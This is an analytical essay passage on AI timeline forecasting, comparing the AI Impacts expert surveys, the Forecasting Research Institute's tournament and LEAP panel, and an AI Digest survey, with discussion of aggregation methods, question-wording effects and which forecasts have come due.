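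Some of the new dates will be testable soon. If AI is compounding its own progress, AECI scores should rise faster in the first half of 2027 than in the past year. If the past year's speed-up was a single jump, their growth should fall back towards the old rate. Outsiders will be able to see which happens only if Anthropic lets METR or someone else publish the scores, including those of its internal models.

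## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI: asking thousands of researchers

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who share a model and much of their evidence. Another approach is to survey many AI researchers and combine their answers. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has done this four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The best-known result, from 2023, is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey, the date for a nearly identical milestone was 2116, so the results are hard to use without knowing how AI Impacts asked the questions and combined the answers.

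*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at two large machine learning conferences, including some who had answered the first AI Impacts survey. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that these researchers expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

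### The four surveys

For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
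|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the HLMI instructions, printed in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. That report put the 2022 forecast for HLMI at 2059, a year earlier than the figure AI Impacts used later.

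AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different sets of questions, so nobody answers every question, and the people who give dates for HLMI are mostly not the people who give dates for FAOL. It also words each timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents give the year by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years (the fixed-years version).

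The dates have moved unevenly. The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The FAOL date moved about 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a separate survey of AI experts, notes that the release significantly affected how respondents saw progress towards human-level AI. The wider invitation in 2023 may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a 13-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier HLMI forecast had a weak basis.

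The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", implies that respondents again gave earlier dates. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. Some answers were out of date by the time they were published. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in the same month as the survey results.

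### From answers to a curve

Each respondent to a timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. (These were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version in 2023.) To get a probability for every other year, AI Impacts fits a Gamma distribution, a curve whose density is proportional to

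t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it. For this respondent, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 work well. The fitted curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found some serious distortions. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which turned a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in 5,000. The method minimises squared differences in probability, so an error of five percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%. Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points. These match the respondents' answers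 more faithfully, but they made little difference to the combined result.

How AI Impacts combines the curves matters much more. Averaging respondents' years does not work, because a few give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for the wait until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts therefore averages the probabilities from all the fitted curves for each year.

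A minority of respondents can pull the mean probability away from the typical respondent's. If one respondent in ten is sure that a milestone will arrive by 2030 and the rest are sure that it won't, the mean probability for 2030 is 10%, although the typical respondent's is zero. At later dates, a minority can hold the mean down. If a quarter of respondents think the milestone will take many centuries, the mean cannot reach 80% before then, however sure the others are. Using the median probability instead removes both effects and gives a steeper curve.

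| Curve from the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median here is six years earlier than the published 2116. The 80% date for FAOL moves much further, from the twenty-ninth century to 2103, when Adamczewski pools the two questions and uses medians. In the data behind that row, one large group of respondents puts the chance of FAOL for 2080 and 2100 near zero and another puts it near certainty, so very few gave answers close to the average of around 50%.

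Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. Another well-regarded method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the result of this method falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But so many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year that the geometric mean would be 0% or 100% too.

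The choice of method should depend on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding whether to prepare for HLMI by the early 2030s has reason to use the mean, because the median would largely hide a well-informed minority. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks. Adamczewski's firmest recommendation is to show how widely respondents disagree, whichever method is used. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

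### Two questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. On that reading, FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

The gap does not come from curve-fitting, because it is already there in the median answers that Adamczewski tabulates:

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
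|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Different people answered the two questions, so few if any contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, but noted that the questions differ in more than their definitions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. It also asked the FAOL respondents about particular occupations before asking them about all occupations.

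The missing assumption can explain only part of the gap. By 2051 the HLMI curve is above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%. If the two milestones were the same event, disruptions such as wars and bans would have to prevent or delay it in at least 60% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened by 2051. Few researchers are likely to expect that much disruption.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. The occupations in the survey include truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Someone who has just pictured a machine performing surgery will probably be more aware of practical obstacles than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

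Respondents may also be misreading the FAOL question, which asks only whether machines could be built to do the work. Sarma and colleagues, who are specialists, describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so a researcher filling in a long questionnaire could make the same mistake. Respondents who did so would be giving the date when society finishes replacing its workers, which could plausibly be decades after the technology is ready.

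If the gap is just an effect of wording, it makes sense to pool the answers, as Adamczewski did to get 2073. If many FAOL respondents were thinking about deployment, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two different events and is a good estimate of neither. Reporting only the HLMI date is harder to defend under either explanation. But Adamczewski found that this date, the earlier of the two, has received far more coverage, so people who have heard of the survey usually know only that one.

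### Asking for a year or a probability

The same table shows the effect of the other variation in wording, which was whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Those who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2043, 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities didn't reach 50% until 2063, 40 years away. AI Impacts combines the two groups, so the published date of 2047 is partly a compromise between their answers.

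Adamczewski shows the same pattern for the job of retail salesperson. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that machines could do this job by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. It asked others for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. The effect appears systematically across the survey's milestones.

Nobody has established why. One possibility is that the wording of each version influences the answer. Respondents asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% have to accept that it will reach 90% at some point, while those asked for the chance within ten years can enter zero, and for FAOL at least half of them did. Giving each version to half the sample stops either from dominating, but the average is right only if the two versions produce errors of similar size in opposite directions, and there is no particular reason to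 think that they do.

Such effects can be much larger for events that people consider unlikely. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of other unlikely events, gave a median of roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

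A larger sample cannot fix any of this. It would only reduce the error from random sampling, which, with 2,778 respondents, is already small compared with a 20-year difference between two wordings.

### Near-term tasks

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be checked against events. In 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, download and fine-tune a large language model without help, and write a song that could pass for a new one by a popular musician. According to VentureBeat, they put AI-written proofs good enough for top mathematics journals 22 years away, in 2045.

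| Task | Survey | Date of 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | Reached at about that time |
| Write simple Python programs | 2022 | about 2027 | Already possible in 2022 |
| Build a payment processing site | 2023 | by 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2023 | by 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Imitate a popular musician's new song | 2023 | by 2028 | Depends on who is listening |
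| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Reached |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Date not yet passed |
| Perform surgery | 2016 | 2053 | Not reached |

The evidence for the two "very probably" entries comes from harder tasks. For the payment site, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. For fine-tuning, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of human researchers and Claude models on AI research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A system that chooses research directions at that level should have little trouble with a routine fine-tuning job. But the survey doesn't specify who judges either task, and a strict judge might, for instance,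 require the payment site to pass a bank's security review.

The Python forecast reflects worst on the survey. OpenAI's Codex had been writing short programs since 2021, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to need five more years to do this. A year later, respondents moved the date to 2025, which was still too late. Researchers who publish at machine learning conferences evidently don't always know what systems outside their own speciality can do.

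The survey's clearly wrong forecasts were all too late, and all concerned work done on a computer. Its forecasts for physical tasks can't be tested yet. Median dates should be too early about as often as they are too late, so the errors look like bias, but they are not independent. Large language models improved faster than expected, and that alone could have made both the programming and mathematics forecasts wrong. Concluding that all the survey's dates are too late by the same proportion would mean applying evidence about software to physical work such as surgery and truck driving.

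Part of the bias may come from academic caution about predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, explains that the field became wary of predictions after earlier researchers promised too much and damaged its reputation. According to the essay, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will stay out of reach for long. If that impression is correct, the dates from the 2023 survey are a poor guide to what its respondents would say today.

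Respondents also gave little weight to AI speeding up its own development. In 2016, AI Impacts asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines that do AI research cause very rapid progress. Only 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it was unlikely to be. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will accelerate research well before it can do every task, and that difference alone would account for much of the gap between its dates and the survey's.

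### Objections and replies

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not answer. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* addresses this kind of objection by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, which were similar for most groups. That rules out some kinds of bias, but the comparison can only use characteristics that are known for people who did not respond, and these do not include their opinions about AI.

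Nonresponse could have skewed the survey's most controversial result, but the possible error is easy to bound. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If nobody who ignored the invitation held this view, the share among everyone invited would be only 6% to 8%. That extreme is implausible, because people ignore surveys for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the subject. But a moderate bias would still matter. If 45% of respondents and 25% of nonrespondents held this view, the overall share would be 28%.

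The early predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed came mostly from people who had chosen to announce a date in public. AI Impacts instead invited everyone in a defined group, which avoids that form of self-selection, although researchers could still choose whether to respond.

Some critics object to the extinction questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, told *Scientific American* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when. Grace replied that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers considered the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace added that everyone who finished the survey had answered questions about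 such outcomes, asked in two different ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other.

That consistency suggests the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question. The number may still be too high, because all the versions asked for a percentage, and the "1 in X" experiment suggests that this format can raise answers enormously. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, even though respondents then expected HLMI 14 years later than they did in 2023. Some people may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

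RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which AI researchers wrote down their concerns in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. RAI UK presents this as a correction to media hype. It is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought that AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

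Some evidence supports the objection that respondents have not studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about basic AI safety concepts. This weakens their estimates of extinction risk more than their estimates of when machines will be able to do particular jobs, because the job estimates depend on knowledge of AI itself. Surveying only specialists in AI timelines would introduce the same self-selection that may affect AGI researchers' predictions.

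Grace and colleagues largely accept the objection about forecasting skill. They acknowledge that experts in a subject often predict it poorly, and that they know of no special forecasting ability among their respondents. They argue that AI researchers still know things that help in making a guess. That is a reasonable case for including researchers' views among other evidence, but not for treating 2047 as an established date. AI Impacts also releases the answers anonymously and draws most of its sample afresh each time, so when a milestone arrives, nobody can check who predicted it well and give that person's next forecast more weight.

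## Forecasting panels: experts, superforecasters and the public

AI Impacts mostly surveys new people each time, so nobody could tell how much of the 13-year shift in its HLMI date came from researchers changing their minds and how much came from different researchers answering. In a forecasting panel, the same people answer repeatedly, which makes it possible to separate the two effects and to compare each person's old forecasts with what happened. In a good panel, each question also has a resolution rule written in advance, forecasters give their reasons in writing, and groups with different kinds of knowledge answer the same questions.

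The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the main panel on AI, which compares experts with superforecasters and the public. Most superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They remained more accurate than other forecasters for several years, but the questions were about world politics rather than technology.

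### The 2022 tournament

The institute first tested these groups on a large scale in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

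The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters both before and after the debate. The groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave a 9% chance.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that in fact occurred:

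| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. The table is therefore better evidence that both groups made one large mistake than that they made four separate ones.

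Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters did better on climate technology and worse on AI. They expected less change than the experts in both fields. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, but the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Expecting little change is sensible in most subjects, and it may be part of what made superforecasters good at geopolitics.

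Individual participants did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors simple rules.

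The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no relationship between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same views on the risks of this century as the least accurate quarter. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because it had only 38 short-range questions, few of them about AI. For now, though, someone's accuracy on short-range questions gives little reason to prefer their forecasts for 2100.

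### How LEAP works

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first results. The first three surveys, or "waves", included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

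| Group | People | Pay | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $2,000 a year | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $1,000 a year | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 a survey | 29 minutes |

Each survey has five or six questions, each with background data and a resolution rule. For example, a question about robotaxis is resolved using the financial reports of ride-hailing companies or, if those are not good enough, the judgement of at least three outside experts. Panelists also explain their answers, and by the third wave they had written 1.7 million words.

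Accuracy prizes give panelists a reason to report what they really think. For yes-or-no questions LEAP uses the Brier score. For quantities, panelists give a median and two other numbers, one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below and one that it has a 75% chance of falling below. The penalty for the lower number is

0.25 × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

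0.75 × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

A forecast that is 20 points too low therefore receives a penalty of 5, and one that is 20 points too high receives a penalty of 15. Raising a forecast by one point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome falls below the forecast and subtracts 0.25 if it falls above. These effects balance when the chance of falling below is exactly 25%, so panelists do best by honestly reporting the value they think has that chance. Prizes can weaken this incentive if only the top few panelists win them, because an extreme forecast then offers a better chance of finishing first.

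LEAP has the same problem with nonresponse as AI Impacts. Of the about 4,000 experts the institute had listed, 280 (7%) completed a survey, while others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered the first survey. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight and found that the main results hardly changed. Like AI Impacts' checks, this cannot rule out that experts who answered hold different opinions from those who did not.

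Some experts also drop out between waves. The number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third, so any comparison over time relies on the people who stayed.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, and these were rarely statistically significant, even though economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI and company employees for optimism. Individuals within each group disagreed much more than the groups did. Compared with the experts, the public expected slower progress on most questions, and superforecasters expected slightly slower progress.

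### The 2026 forecasts of AGI

In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

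According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. This puts the unconditional median at about 2057, though the estimate is approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

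The panel's date is also late compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which put HLMI at 2047. Unlike HLMI, LEAP's AGI need not do physical work or be cheaper than people, so it should arrive sooner. Part of the difference may come from the time it takes a majority of experts to agree that AGI has arrived. The two projects also worded their questions and combined the answers differently, which may explain some of it.

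Wave 8 also repeated a question from wave 1 about AI's effect on society by 2040. It used the "technological Richter scale" of the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The means below come from people who answered both times:

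| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the respondents are the same, these shifts are real changes of mind, but they are small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level. The clearest change was among superforecasters, whose most common choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

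The gap between experts and superforecasters halved over nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. A 2022 tournament designed for persuasion had barely changed either group's views. Watching AI improve seems to have brought the groups closer together than the tournament did, although the two exercises asked about different things. LEAP will not determine which group was more accurate, because it treats this question as too subjective to resolve.

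The panel also forecast when AI would complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, whereas extrapolating METR's trend gave a date between October 2026 and February 2027.

### Forecasts that have come due

Enough time has passed to compare some of LEAP's short-range forecasts with events:

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
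|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% (experts) | 5.7% |

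All four forecasts were too low or seem certain to be. The 33% score on the coding benchmark matched the median expert's forecast for 2030, so it came about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* took this as a sign that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four previous leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so it is weak evidence about the size of the improvement, though it is enough to settle the forecasting question.

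Experts may have made this error by assuming that time horizons would keep growing at their long-run rate. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies a doubling time of seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend, but horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. Three days before the survey closed, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview already showed almost all of the growth that experts had expected by the end of the year.

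The forecast of AI use at work is harder to judge. LEAP told panelists that generative AI had assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, so their median forecast of 4% implied a doubling. The economists who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% for 2025 comes from the same revised method, use grew by about 40%, and the panel overestimated growth but started from too low a figure. The 5.7% figure also falls within the median expert's middle range of 2.5% to 6%.

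In the written reasons, one panelist raised another problem with this question by asking how to count a brief that would take a person five hours but takes 30 minutes with AI. If it counts as 30 minutes, better AI could lower the measured share of assisted work. LEAP dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis after the reasons showed that panelists had read it in opposite ways. In a survey without written reasons, such confusion would have looked like disagreement about the future.

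Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18. Todd is a LEAP panelist and chose which forecasts to compare, both Todd's own and other people's. Company leaders' statements are also hard to compare with panel forecasts, because nobody fixed the questions or the resolution rules in advance.

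Among the groups that answered fixed questions, experts have the best record on AI, mainly because of the 2022 tournament. Their lead over superforecasters may not last. In wave 8, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI and for 8-hour tasks, and predicted a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year. Superforecasters started further behind but seem to have updated faster.

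Some forecasts of progress look too high. In 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the public predicted 5% and superforecasters 2%. The share in late 2024 was about 0.27%. *Fortune* reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans" (November 2026) that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, which is about 0.5% of the total if, as LEAP estimates, there are 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Even allowing for other operators, the share would need to grow extraordinarily fast within a year to reach the experts' 7%, and the superforecasters' 2% looks closest. As with climate technology in 2022, caution was an advantage in forecasting progress that depended on building and approving physical things.

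### When panelists decide the outcome

LEAP prefers to resolve questions from published data, but no dataset records whether AI progress has been "rapid". For such questions, the panel itself supplies the answer. In wave 1 the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| Scenario | AI's general role | Freelance software jobs AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Capable assistant | About half of those that take a person 8 hours |
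| Moderate | Effective collaborator | Almost all of those that take up to five days |
| Rapid | Rival to the best human minds | All of them, at least as well as any person |

It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would in December 2030 choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The November 2025 white paper reported these figures as probabilities, including a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panelists had predicted shares of a vote. The same predicted share can go with very different probabilities. A panelist who is certain that the vote will split 28, 49 and 23 answers 23% for rapid, but sees no chance that most panelists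 will choose it. A panelist who expects a unanimous vote, and thinks there is a 23% chance it will be for rapid, also answers 23%.

Even a correct forecast of the panel's verdict would not be a forecast of AI progress, because the panel could be wrong. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gave an example. Someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really were rapid and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

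(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

This person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%, more than half as high again as the chance of rapid progress.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report later that month. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately but no longer gives the probability that experts assign to rapid progress, which LEAP did not ask for.

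The forum post also criticized the slow scenario for coming close to AGI. Progress in software has since weakened that complaint. A 50% success rate on 8-hour jobs was the "slow" outcome for 2030, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level on METR's tasks by February 2026, though freelance jobs are messier than those tasks. But the slow scenario also includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and the rapid one includes robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. If software is far ahead of robotics in 2030, panelists' votes will depend partly on which they think matters more.

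Settling questions by vote gives an imprecise idea such as AGI some kind of test, which AI Impacts' HLMI question lacks. However, people who predicted few votes for "rapid" could improve their own scores by voting for something else, so the institute plans to use a scoring method that rewards truthful votes. For the AGI question, forecasters directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But the question is unlikely ever to resolve as written, because LEAP has committed to three years of surveys and the median answer is 24 years away. Accuracy prizes can therefore do little to encourage careful forecasts on it.

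### The AI 2025 survey

The LEAP forecasts were too low partly because the typical panelist did not expect fast progress. A survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, offers a comparison with people who did. Around the start of 2025, it collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 volunteers, mostly recruited through the project's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the forecasts together.

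Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their answers reflect the views of a particular community rather than the field as a whole.

| Question | Latest value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
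| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, the volunteers were about right overall, with one forecast too high and two too low. On the FrontierMath question, which LEAP also asked, their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. LEAP's experts forecast 31% several months later. The volunteers' least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some wrote that they expected companies to hide high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity competitions might also be good at cyberattacks.

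Volunteers who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it earlier, though the difference was well within chance. The survey therefore does not support the idea that the volunteers did well because they believed in short timelines. More likely, they did well because people who volunteer for such a survey follow benchmarks closely. As in the 2022 tournament, neither side of the long-range argument was clearly more accurate over a short period.

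Revenue was the largest miss, and even these enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies earned. Part of the error came from the starting figure they saw, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest.

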